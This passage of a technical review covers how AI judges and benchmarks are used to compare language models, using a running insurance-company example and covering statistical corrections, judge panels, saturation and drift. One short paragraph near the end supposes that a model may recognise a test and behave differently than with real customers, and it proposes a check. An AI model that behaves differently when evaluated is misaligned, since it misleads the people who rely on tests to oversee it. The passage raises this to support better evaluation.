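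Ao and colleagues saved much less when people had to judge each comparison separately. On chatbot answers from the MT-Bench dataset, using a judge's scores to plan the audits reduced the cost by only 3% compared with planning from the human labels alone. They also designed a selection procedure for such cases that makes few assumptions about the scores. In a test with four candidates, its error bars were sound in all 1,000 runs, but it never reached a decision within 2,000 rounds.

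### Dividing a budget among several judges

The company may also have several judges with different prices. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, study how to divide a fixed budget among them when each judge's scores vary from one run to the next. For each item, the best judge is the one with the lowest value of:

cost per verdict × variance of its verdicts

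Suppose a cheap judge costs one cent per score and an expensive one costs four. On an easy letter, their scores have standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.2, so variance times cost in dollars is 0.0009 for the cheap judge and 0.0016 for the expensive one. The company should use the cheap judge, because the average of four cheap scores is more precise than one expensive score and costs the same. On a hard letter, where the cheap judge's standard deviation is 0.6, its variance times cost rises to 0.0036, and the company should use the expensive judge. It has no reason to use both on the same letter unless they tie on this measure.

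Nobody knows these variances in advance, so Lee and colleagues' method first runs every judge a few times on every item and estimates the variances with a safety margin. It then spends the rest of the budget on the judge that looks best for each item. On a public dataset of chatbot answers with three judges, this consistently produced smaller errors than splitting the budget equally among them. All three judges had the same price, so the gain came only from differences in variance.

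The method assumes that every judge is right on average, which the company can't assume about B. In the experiment, errors stopped falling before they reached zero, and Lee and colleagues suggest that the judges' average scores may have differed from the target. The method helps reduce noise, but the company still needs verified letters to correct the bias.

*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) combines several judges with human labels. Its method can use a cheap judge to grade a very large number of letters, an expensive judge to grade some of them and correct the cheap one, and staff to grade a few and correct the expensive one. It uses a fully verified sample to estimate how closely all the verdicts are related, then works out which judges to run together and how often.

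They tested it with 250 fully labelled cases in each of three experiments, and it had smaller errors than every alternative at every budget. One experiment estimated how often people preferred Claude 2.1 to an early version of GPT-4, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges. Among the simpler choices, Flash alone was best on a small budget and both judges together were best on a large one. Pro alone was never best, because its verdicts were no more closely related to people's than Flash's.

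Another experiment let a judge reason for up to 500 words about whether a mathematical solution contained an error. When it reasoned for longer, its verdicts tracked the right answers more closely, but they didn't generally become less biased. Using a judge that reasons for longer may therefore reduce the number of letters that staff must read, but they will still have to read some.

### The limit on savings

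Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how many labels any correction of this kind can save. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the verified outcomes. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, an unbiased method needs at least a fraction 1 − ρ² of the labels that would be needed without the judge. Prediction-powered inference with the best λ reaches this limit.

In the running example, ρ² is 0.375 for X and 0.50 for Y. To match the precision of 500 verified letters per model, staff would have to read about 313 letters from X and 250 from Y. That would take about 94 hours instead of nearly 170.

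The same paper shows that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge agrees with the verified outcome no more often than the model succeeds, provided both rates are at least 50%. In that case, the correction saves at most half of the labels. The reason is that the judge's mistakes are then at least as common as the failures it is supposed to find. Suppose 90% of a model's letters are good and the judge is right about 90% of them. The saving depends on which mistakes it makes:

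| Judge's mistakes | ρ² | Labels needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| It fails good letters | 0.44 | 556 |
| Half of each kind | 0.20 | 802 |
| It passes bad letters | 0 | 1,000 |

The judge in the last row passes every letter, so it is right 90% of the time but provides no information. If it instead failed a random 10% of letters, it would give an unbiased estimate of the pass rate and agree with staff 82% of the time, but its verdicts still would not reduce the number of labels needed.

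Measured savings were usually below the limit. Dorner and colleagues used leading models of 2024 as judges and found that the best possible correction would save less than half of the labels on MMLU and MT-Bench, except when a strong judge graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts increased the savings somewhat, to slightly more than half on MMLU for a model that was 5% less accurate than the judge. Newer judges are more capable, but so are the models they grade, and the theorem depends on the judge's ability relative to the model's.

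The limit of one half doesn't apply when judging is much easier than the task itself. A judge that checks whether a letter mentions the claim number can be almost perfect even if it couldn't write the letter. If the judge's error rate is ε times the model's, the number of labels can fall by a factor of up to 2/ε. For a model that fails 10% of the time and a judge that is wrong 2% of the time, ε is 0.2 and the factor can be up to 10. A company that wants to replace an expensive model with a cheaper, weaker one can benefit in the same way by using the expensive model as the judge.

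The proof also assumes that people label a random sample. Choosing the cases more carefully can save more labels, as the banking queries show. However, Dorner and colleagues found that dividing cases into groups and correcting each group separately rarely saved more than half of the labels for the strongest models.

The theorem covers only methods that remain unbiased whatever mistakes the judge makes. If many earlier comparisons had shown that B's bias hardly varies between models, the company could use that as a prior and verify fewer letters from each new model. But B's bias is 10 points for X and 3.5 for Y. If the company measured this bias only on X and subtracted 10 points from both scores, it would estimate 50% for X and 48.5% for Y, and still choose the wrong model.

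## Controlled tests of judges and of judge panels

The insurance company could rely more on B, the AI judge, if someone had already tested it against human verdicts. Developers often publish such a test with a new judge. They rank the same set of models with the judge and by human votes, then report how well the two rankings agree.

### Wide gaps and narrow gaps

Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, repeated this test on eight popular automatic evaluators. The best known is AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed *reference model* and reports how often the tested model wins. The human ranking came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The measure of agreement was Kendall's τ, which, ignoring ties, is:

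τ = (pairs of models ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than guessing. Xu and colleagues calculated τ for all pairs of models, then only for pairs with similar scores on the evaluator.

| Evaluator | All pairs | Scores within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
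| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| MixEval | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.08 |

Recent papers that use these evaluators typically report improvements of about 2 points. For gaps smaller than that, the length-adjusted AlpacaEval agreed with the human ranking on about 60% of pairs, compared with 93% of all pairs. The last column has the fewest pairs, so the differences between evaluators in it are not very informative, but every evaluator did much worse there than over the full range.

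An evaluator can score well overall even if it can't choose between similar models. Suppose ten models come in five pairs, with the two models in each pair almost equally good and the pairs far apart in quality. Of the 45 possible comparisons, 40 are between models from different pairs and are easy. An evaluator that gets those 40 right and guesses at random on the other 5 has an average τ of 40/45, or 0.89, which is higher than any figure in the table. If X and Y are about equally good, the company should therefore start from something like the 60%, not the 93%.

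The human ranking is also least certain for similar models, which may explain part of the drop but probably not all of it. Even if Chatbot Arena had the wrong order for one close pair in five, an evaluator that agreed with it 60% of the time would be right only about 66% of the time, assuming their mistakes were independent.

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns of a similar problem in tests of search engines, and recommends comparing a judge's labels with people's labels for each document as well as comparing the final rankings.

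The choice of reference model also affects rankings. Xu and colleagues used 55,000 public votes from Chatbot Arena to rank models by how often they beat one fixed opponent. Even with human votes, these rankings had a τ of only 0.40 to 0.58 with the official Arena ranking, depending on the opponent. The τ was lowest when the opponent was the GPT-4 version that AlpacaEval uses as its reference. A very strong opponent beats all weak models nearly every time, so their scores hardly differ.

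WildBench, another evaluator, averages the results from three reference models. For gaps under 2 points, this average had a τ of 0.46, although none of the three references had a τ above 0 on its own. But the average took three times as many comparisons as a single reference. When Xu and colleagues spread AlpacaEval's usual number of comparisons over several references, the results didn't consistently improve.

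### A judge that models overtook

A judge can also fail because the answers have become too hard for it to mark. *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems on which leading models were scoring around 85%. The benchmark's developers trained its AI judge, Omni-Judge, to decide whether a model's final answer is equivalent to a reference answer.

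The researchers first cleaned the problems so that they wouldn't mistake flawed problems for judging errors. They converted every problem to valid LaTeX, the standard typesetting language for mathematics. A PhD-level mathematician then read the whole set twice to check that each problem was solvable and that a judge could verify the answer. They looked for missing information online or with the help of GPT-5.1.

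The cleaning changed 647 problems. It also identified 247 that don't suit a judge that compares final answers. Of these, 115 ask for a proof, 61 involve an image, 54 ask for an estimate and 25 are defective, for instance because the question gives away the solution. Some problems belong to more than one group. Setting aside the 247 leaves 4,181 clean problems. The revised dataset is called Omni-MATH-2.

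Five models answered the clean problems, and both Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini marked the answers. Gemini 3 Pro came first when GPT-5 mini was the judge, but not when Omni-Judge was. The scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 also differed substantially between the judges, while those of GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking hardly changed. For every model, the judges differed most on the hardest problems.

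To find out which judge was wrong, two PhD-level mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 cases in which the judges disagreed about an answer by GPT-5. The dataset was at fault in 14 of them. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest, mostly because it misjudged whether two answers were equivalent. In one case, the two answers differed only in whether a fraction was simplified.

The 96.4% is a share of only the answers the judges disagreed about, which were about 8% of GPT-5's answers. Omni-Judge therefore probably marked about 7% of all GPT-5's answers wrongly, plus any that both judges got wrong. That would matter little if the model failed 40% of the problems, but if it failed only 7%, the judge would make as many mistakes as the model. As models improve, they can therefore come to make fewer mistakes than a judge that hasn't become any worse. This happens sooner on harder problems because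 their answers are harder to compare.

A judge doesn't have to be as capable as the model it marks, at least if it has a reference answer. GPT-5 mini is smaller than GPT-5, but it was right in nearly all of the sampled disagreements. Checking whether two formulas are equal is usually easier than finding one, but it can still be difficult. One of GPT-5's answers was ⌈n(n+1)/3⌉ and the reference answer was a long sum. The mathematicians needed help from several AI models to prove that the two are equal.

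On the clean problems, Ballon and colleagues audited only cases in which the judges disagreed about GPT-5's answers. GPT-5's total score barely changed between judges, so Omni-Judge must have failed about as many of GPT-5's right answers as it passed wrong ones. An important gap is that the audit left out the answers by Claude and DeepSeek, whose scores changed most. On the 247 unsuitable problems, the team checked all 176 disagreements, across all five models. Omni-Judge was wrong in 64.8% of those and GPT-5 mini in 6.8%. The rest were too ambiguous to decide or had no reference answer.

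### Picking judges for each text

A judge may be good at one kind of text and bad at another, so a panel might do better by using each judge only where it is strong. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, tested this idea with a system called Jury-on-Demand. Ten AI judges, ranging from a small Llama model to Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored summaries and answers that models had written from retrieved documents. People had scored the same texts for relevance, completeness and groundedness (sticking to the sources).

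Jury-on-Demand works in three steps:

1. For each judge, it learns from the human scores to predict when that judge will be close to them, using features of the text such as length, readability and topic.
2. For each new text, it selects the judges with the highest predicted reliability.
3. It averages their scores, weighted by predicted reliability.

If the selected judges have reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and give scores of 5 and 3, the result is (0.9 × 5 + 0.6 × 3) / 1.5 = 4.2.

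The table shows Kendall's τ with the human scores for the groundedness of answers, averaged over ten random divisions of the data:

| Method | τ |
|---|---|
| Plain average of all ten judges | 0.58 |
| Best single judge | 0.63 |
| All ten judges, one fixed weight each | 0.65 |
| Jury-on-Demand | 0.68 |

Fixed weights account for 0.07 of the 0.10 improvement over the plain average, and choosing judges for each text adds the other 0.03. But on completeness, the fixed weights did worse than the plain average on all three sets of answers, while Jury-on-Demand did better on all three. Jury-on-Demand also had the highest average τ in all six combinations of task and quality.

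The judge Gemini 2.0 Flash often gave full marks to long answers that weren't grounded in their sources, and Jury-on-Demand learned to select it only rarely for long answers.

### Keeping weak judges

In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) argues against dropping judges just because they are often wrong. The argument depends on *calibration*, which here means using verified cases to adjust the panel's probabilities so that the panel is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80%.

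If the company knows each judge's accuracy p and the judges' errors are independent, the best weight for each vote is ln(p / (1−p)). This is 0.85 for a judge that is right 70% of the time and −0.85 for one that is right 30% of the time. The second judge is just as useful, because the company can reverse its verdicts. Only a judge that is right exactly half the time adds nothing. An extra judge can't make the panel's probabilities worse on average if the company knows how to interpret its votes.

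Li tested this on four benchmarks in which one answer in each pair is known to be better. The panels had between 38 and 174 judges, many of them *reward models*, models trained to score answers. Before calibration, dropping weak judges helped. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs, the full panel was right 73.9% of the time and the best three judges 80.3%. After calibration, keeping only the best five judges raised the log loss on all four benchmarks, by 19% to 123%.

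These calibrated results are hard to believe. On JudgeBench, calibration raised the accuracy of a simple majority vote from 70.4% to 100%. The calibration uses only the panel's overall vote, so it can't distinguish two pairs of answers that received the same vote. The data may have listed the better answer first in nearly every pair, in which case the calibration could learn to pick the first answer. The log losses come from the same calibrated probabilities, so they are doubtful too. The theoretical argument still holds, but this experiment adds little support to it.

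### When to stop adding judges

Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, ask whether each extra judge is worth its cost. They measure error as the average squared difference between the panel's probability and the verified outcome, which is 0.25 for a panel that always gives a probability of 50%. Their method starts with no judges and repeatedly adds the one that most reduces this error on a set of labelled cases. It stops when the best remaining judge would reduce the error by less than a threshold, usually 0.005.

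With the earlier accuracies of 80% for B and 70% for C, B alone has an error of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If C's mistakes are independent of B's, adding C cuts the error to about 0.143, a reduction well over the threshold. But if both are wrong on 15% of pairs, the error falls only to 0.159, and the company should leave C out, even though C's accuracy is the same in both cases.

Zhu and colleagues call a judge that adds almost nothing a *copy* and one that helps across all cases a *complement*. A *specialist* helps only with some kinds of case, so the method uses it only for those. They tested this with up to seven judges, most of them small open-weight models:

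| Benchmark | Best single judge | Selected judges | Average verdicts per case | All judges combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (following instructions) | 0.218 | 0.188 | 3.5 | 0.180 |
| JailbreakBench (safety) | 0.118 | 0.109 | 2.3 | 0.107 |
| RewardBench (better of two answers) | 0.031 | 0.029 | 1.8 | 0.020 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.073 | 0.068 | 1.7 | 0.054 |
| Arena100K (Chatbot Arena votes) | 0.232 | 0.232 | 1.0 | 0.229 |

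The last column shows the error of the best method that learned from labelled cases how to combine all the judges. This error was lower than that of the selected judges in nine of ten settings and practically equal in the tenth. Selecting judges saved money but rarely improved the verdicts. On Arena100K, even the full panel was only slightly better than always predicting 50%.

Selecting judges is more useful when a panel contains near-duplicates. When Zhu and colleagues added four exact copies of one judge to the LLMBar panel, their method ignored the copies. A rival method, which weights judges by their estimated reliability, counted the copied votes as independent evidence. Its error rose from 0.206 to 0.286, which is worse than always predicting 50%.

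The choice of specialists was less stable. Even the most frequent choices on LLMBar appeared in only five or six of ten random splits of the data. The best threshold also varied between benchmarks. Raising the threshold to 0.02 reduced the error on LLMBar but increased it on MATH-500.

### Why the panel studies disagree

The studies partly disagree because their goals differ. Li's raw results favour a small panel for picking the better answer, while the argument for a large panel concerns well-calibrated probabilities. Zhu and colleagues also consider the cost of each verdict. The insurance company pays about a cent for a verdict and $10 for a staff check, so it has to economise on verified cases but has little reason to economise on judges.

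*A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, a companion study by Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), shows why the number of verified cases matters. It compares two ways of combining judges' verdicts. One learns a few numbers, such as a weight for each judge. The other keeps a table with a separate probability for every combination of verdicts. Seven judges that each choose between two letters can produce 128 combinations, so with 200 verified pairs the company would have fewer than two per combination on average.

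The simpler approach had the lower error in 16 of 20 combinations of benchmark and number of labels, and the difference was statistically clear in 11. The table also worked better with a few judges than with all seven. On a set of news summaries, the error was 0.045 with selected judges and 0.059 with the full panel. The table had a clear advantage on artificial data where the right answer depended on how six judges' verdicts combined, but it needed about 500 labels to cover all the combinations of verdicts.

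The right panel size therefore depends on how many verified cases the company has, because it needs them to learn how to use the information each extra judge adds. Kohli's nine judges, worth about two independent votes, decided by majority, which gives every judge the same weight. Learned weights can improve on that, but the judges' errors would still be correlated. With a few hundred verified pairs, the company could run every judge that isn't a near-copy of another and learn a weight for each. With only a few dozen, one or two judges would be safer.

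### Estimating judge and model effects together

All these methods establish a judge's reliability before comparing models. UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial* describes a statistical framework, which Dubois and colleagues set out in *Skewed Score*, that estimates a judge's reliability and compares models at the same time. The framework uses *generalised linear models*, which express an outcome as a sum of separate effects.

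For letters that staff or B grade as a pass or a fail, the company could write:

log-odds of a pass = a + b × (Y wrote it) + c × (B graded it) + d × (Y wrote it and B graded it)

Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it isn't. The term b is the real difference between the models, as staff see it, c is B's general leniency, and d is any extra leniency towards Y. UK AISI notes that judges tend to give higher grades to models from their own family, a bias that d can capture.

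In the earlier example, staff would pass 50% of X's letters and 55% of Y's, while B passes 60% and 58.5%. The true values are a = 0, b = 0.20, c = 0.41 and d = −0.26. B passes more of both models' letters than staff would, but the excess is smaller for Y.

The framework is Bayesian, so the company starts with a prior for d. The table shows how much this matters if the results match those percentages and the company has 200 staff grades and 10,000 grades from B for each model, on separate letters:

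| Assumption about B's favouritism (d) | Estimate of b | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| It is zero | −0.06 | X |
| Prior centred on zero, standard deviation 0.1 | −0.01 | Nearly equal |
| Prior centred on zero, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.16 | Y |
| No assumption | 0.20 | Y |

If the company leaves out d, B's grades outweigh the staff's because there are many more of them, and the wrong model wins. If it assumes nothing about d, the estimate is right in this example, but it depends entirely on the staff grades and has a standard error of 0.20. The framework makes this choice explicit and reports a range of plausible values instead of a single number. It can't be used to predict B's favouritism on models that staff haven't graded.

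The same equation can include other causes, such as the length of a letter. Other versions handle grades on a scale or counts of mistakes.

### Wrong labels and unfamiliar answers

A test of a judge is unreliable if its labels are wrong. One Omni-MATH problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n such that mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference answer lists four pairs, but 9 and 2 also work, since 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave a more general answer that was correct. GPT-5 mini followed its instruction to trust the reference answer and marked GPT-5's answer wrong. Omni-Judge marked the answer correct, but for the wrong reasons. Scoring the judges against the reference answer would have credited GPT-5 mini for an incorrect verdict.

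Labels can also leave out good responses that nobody planned for. On 28 of the problems with images, GPT-5 replied that it didn't have enough information to solve them, and Ballon and colleagues confirmed that this was true. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. On a problem that asked for an estimate, GPT-5's answer would have earned 18.44 points out of 20 under the contest's rules, but the judge gave it no credit.

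Even with perfect labels, a judge's accuracy may not carry over to other subject areas or tasks. Jury-on-Demand learned from some of the texts in each dataset and was tested on others from the same datasets. When Li and colleagues applied it to subject areas it hadn't learned from, only some of what it had learned still helped. Among single judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the best at judging whether summaries were grounded, but one of the worst at judging whether they were complete.

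New models can also change the mix of answers that a judge is given. Li and colleagues broke down three judges' results by answer length, and all three did worse on longer answers. Suppose B judges 95% of short letters correctly and 75% of long ones. If a quarter of the letters in last year's test were long, B's accuracy was 90%. If three quarters of the letters from this year's models are long, its accuracy falls to 80%, although B hasn't changed. The company can correct for length by weighting the old results to match the new letters. Its staff have to read some of the new letters themselves to find differences that the company hasn't thought of.

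## What benchmarks in use reveal over time

Controlled tests cover only a few evaluators at a time. Developers have published thousands of scores for their models, and researchers can search these scores for suites whose results conflict with the rest or no longer distinguish the best models from one another. But nobody assigned models to suites at random, so a pattern in the scores usually has several possible explanations.

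### How well suites agree

Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, rated 15 benchmarks by running 11 models from four families on them. They used three measures:

- *Agreement* is the average Kendall's τ between a benchmark's ranking of the models and the rankings from other benchmarks in the same field.
- *Separation* is the standard deviation of the models' scores divided by their mean, times the square root of the share of model pairs that are more than 2 points apart.
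- *Alignment* is e^(−12 × inversion rate). An inversion occurs when a larger model gets a question wrong and a smaller one from the same family gets it right.

They also combined the three into an overall quality score.

| Benchmark | Range of scores | Agreement | Separation | Alignment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 0–53% | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 49–87% | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
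| ARC (science questions) | 56–95% | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 24–53% | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 9–40% | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.55 |

Of the 15 benchmarks, AIME 2024 had the lowest agreement with the others but the highest overall score. The published figures are consistent with weights of 30% for agreement, 30% for separation and 40% for alignment, with agreement first rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With those weights, going from the lowest agreement in the table to the highest changes the overall score by only about 0.04.

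The other two measures favour hard suites. The models' scores spanned 38 points on MATH-500 and only 31 on SuperGPQA, but SuperGPQA's separation score was twice as high because the models' average score on it was much lower. Hard suites also have few inversions when small models get almost nothing right. AIME 2024's alignment score corresponds to an inversion rate of about 1.4%, but the weakest model scored zero on it and so could not have caused any inversions. SIQA's rate was about 12%, which could reflect bad questions or lucky guesses.

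*Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covered more benchmarks by using only published results. It collected scores on 158 benchmarks from the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. Its index gives roughly equal weight to how well a benchmark separates models, how far the models are from a perfect score, and how many capable models report a result. Humanity's Last Exam ranked first and GSM8K ranked 140th.

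The index doesn't measure whether a benchmark's answer key is correct. Errors in the key lower every model's score, and the index counts the lost points as room for improvement. Humanity's Last Exam could therefore rank first despite its many doubtful chemistry and biology answers. A company can use the index to find suites that still separate strong models, but it has to audit the questions separately.

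### Predicting one suite from others

If suites agree closely enough, a model's score on one can be predicted from its scores on others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) tested this on 84 models and 133 benchmarks in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. They found published scores for 23.3% of the model-benchmark pairs and built a system called BenchPress to estimate the rest.

BenchPress gives each model two numbers and each benchmark two weights. It predicts a score by multiplying each of the model's numbers by the matching weight and adding the results, on a transformed scale that keeps scores between 0% and 100%. It fits the numbers while holding the weights fixed, then fits the weights while holding the numbers fixed, and repeats.

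When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid known scores, BenchPress predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points. Five well-chosen benchmarks were enough to predict a model's other scores with a median error of 3.93 points. For 27 newly released models, BenchPress had a median error of 4.83 points when it used only data from before each release and five scores for the new model.

Errors of this size matter little for separating strong models from weak ones, but they are larger than many gaps between leading models. BenchPress preserved 92.1% of pairwise rankings with a five-point margin. The insurance company could use BenchPress to rule out weak candidates, but not to choose between X and Y if they are two points apart.

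The company can also use predictions to judge how much a new suite adds. If it can predict suite D's scores to within a point or two, D provides little new evidence about which model is better. D may still be worth running. Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out that individual answers can show where a model fails or whether it may have seen the test before.

### Shared ability or shared flaw

Suites might agree because they measure the same ability. For example, a model that reasons well should do better at both mathematics and programming. Suites can also agree because they use the same question format, because their questions leaked into the same training data, or because developers tune their models for all of them.

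Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, found a case where agreement was misleading. They had 16 AI models rate transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching. Trained experts had rated the same lessons, and the data included estimates of how much each teacher's students had learned that year.

The models' ratings agreed more with each other than with the experts' ratings, and they often correlated negatively with learning gains. Combining the models by using only unanimous verdicts, or by giving more weight to models that did well on benchmarks of teaching knowledge, made the match with learning worse. Part of the mismatch could be noise, since each model rated part of one lesson and the learning estimates covered a whole year. But noise normally pulls a correlation towards zero, so it doesn't easily explain a negative one.

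Disagreement between benchmarks is just as ambiguous. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool that finds questions on a given topic across more than 20 benchmark suites. On questions about Hinduism, a model could rank near the top on a multiple-choice test but near the bottom when it had to choose the right ending for a text. Either set of questions could be faulty, or the two formats could require different skills.

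Random error can also make a sound suite look like an outlier. Suppose two suites measure the same ability, but one's scores would correlate at 0.5 with scores from a fresh set of similar questions, and the other's at 0.9. The two suites' scores should then correlate at only √(0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.67. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so chance may explain much of its low agreement with other benchmarks.

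If C disagrees with A and B, the company should therefore first split C's 150 claims into two random halves and check whether both favour Y. If they don't, the disagreement may be chance. If they do, staff should read the letters on which C's verdict differs most from B's. They may find that C's lists of facts are wrong, or that B overlooks missing facts. Only C checks those facts, so the company shouldn't drop it just because A and B disagree with it.

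### Why more tasks may not settle a ranking

A ranking can also depend on the software around the models. An AI agent consists of a model and a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model tools and carries out its actions. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 29,923 task attempts from nine agent benchmarks, covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds. They describe each attempt as:

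log-odds of success = baseline + task + model + scaffold + (task × model) + (task × scaffold) + (model × scaffold)

The last three terms allow for combinations that do better or worse than their parts would suggest. A scaffold that helps every model equally doesn't change the ranking of models, but one that suits X better than Y can change it.

Let M be the variance between models, TM the variance from task–model combinations, MS the variance from model–scaffold combinations, and R the remaining variance. With t tasks and s scaffolds, the reliability of the model ranking is:

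M / (M + TM/t + MS/s + R/(t × s))

A value of 1 means that the differences between models would persist with new tasks and scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks TM/t and R/(t × s) but leaves MS/s unchanged. Suppose M, TM and MS are all 1 and R is 3.3:

| Scaffolds | Tasks | Attempts per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 500 | 1,000 | 0.66 |
| 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.67 |
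| 4 | 50 | 200 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 50 | 400 | 0.87 |

Real benchmarks showed the same pattern. The reliability of the model ranking ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, and even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised it by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 web-browsing tasks, reliability would have risen only from 0.148 to 0.153.

Hardy and colleagues' estimates of how well two scaffolds would agree on the ranking of models are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. For Online-Mind2Web, the estimate was 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577.

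Rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold were much more reliable, at 0.935 to 0.994. If the insurance company buys a finished product, these are the relevant figures. If it plans to put X or Y into its own software, a leaderboard that tested them in other software may not predict which will do better.

Adding benchmarks improved projected reliability more than adding tasks from one benchmark, as the variance formula for suites would suggest. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks raised projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Running about 14 tasks from each would give 0.71 and cost roughly $8,100, compared with more than $47,000 for running everything.

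The pooled ranking also matched four other agent benchmarks better than a simple average of scores did, with an average τ of 0.79 against 0.46. Three of those four comparisons used only six or seven models. Even after pooling, the order of many neighbouring models was little better than chance.

### How suites become saturated

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark "saturated" if its leading models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level any model seems able to reach. If the leaders are indistinguishable at a lower level, it calls the benchmark "stagnated", since the scores of better models may differ measurably again.

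Their index compares the best score with the fifth best:

saturation index = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the gap

An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with the measurement error. The formula doesn't test separately for a ceiling, so in practice it can't distinguish saturation from stagnation.

Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 text benchmarks, most of them taken from developers' reports or widely cited papers. Twenty-nine had a saturation index of at least 0.7, which the researchers count as high. The share with high saturation was 42.9% among benchmarks released within the past two years and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant.

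The count of 29 depends heavily on how the researchers calculated the standard error. They replaced the number of questions with its square root to keep very large benchmarks from dominating. For a benchmark with 1,000 questions, where the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 88%, the formula uses about 32 questions and gives an index of 0.75, which counts as saturated. Using all 1,000 questions would give an index of nearly zero.

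When the researchers used the full number of questions, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The index is therefore more useful for comparing suites than for deciding whether to retire one. The finding that larger benchmarks are less saturated also follows partly from how the index is defined, because more questions reduce the standard error.

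The study found no meaningful difference in saturation between public benchmarks and those with private test sets, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the true rate for private benchmarks could be from about 7% to 93%. Keeping a test set private can still prevent contamination, but it can't stop models from becoming good enough to answer nearly every question.

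### Gradual drift and sudden breaks

Contamination can raise scores without a matching improvement in ability. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) concludes from three experiments that benchmark scores reflect a mixture of memorisation and generalisation. Models' sensitivity to superficial changes in the questions was related to how contaminated the material was. The insurance company can therefore reword some of A's questions without changing the answers and see whether X or Y loses more points.

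Training on questions similar to a benchmark's can raise a model's score much as leaked test items do. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a model with different shares of Chatbot Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on Arena-Hard, which uses similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other tasks.

A model may also recognise a test and behave differently than it would with customers. Leaderboard scores can't show this, because they all come from tests. The company could compare letters written for a test with letters the same model wrote for similar claims in ordinary use. If staff passed many more of the test letters, the model might have recognised the test, or the claims might still have differed in some way.

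Judges can change while keeping the same name, and published scores often don't show this. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that the scores they collected may come from different judges, test software and benchmark versions. They note that different test software alone can shift a score by more than 5 points. The models can change too. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version of a model on Chatbot Arena's leaderboard matched the one its developer offered to customers.

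The company can watch for a new version of B by saving B's verdicts on 100 pairs of letters and having B judge the same pairs again every month. If B normally changes its verdict on 3% of pairs, the chance of ten or more changes without an update is about one in a thousand.

| Cause | Usual form of the change | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions spread into training data | Drift overall, but a jump for a newly exposed model | Reword some questions |
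| Developers tune models for a suite | Drift | Write new questions of the same kind |
| Models approach the maximum score | Drift | Compare the gap between leaders with its error |
| A new model recognises tests | A break for that model | Compare test letters with ordinary ones |
| The provider updates a judge | A break for every model | Rerun stored letters |
| Maintainers correct an answer key | A break for every model | Rescore stored answers |

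An evaluator known to have changed abruptly should get a new record, while one that drifts should have its older results discounted gradually. Fixed Share can respond to either kind of change, but it needs verified outcomes, whereas most of these checks can flag a possible change without them.

### Which scores developers publish

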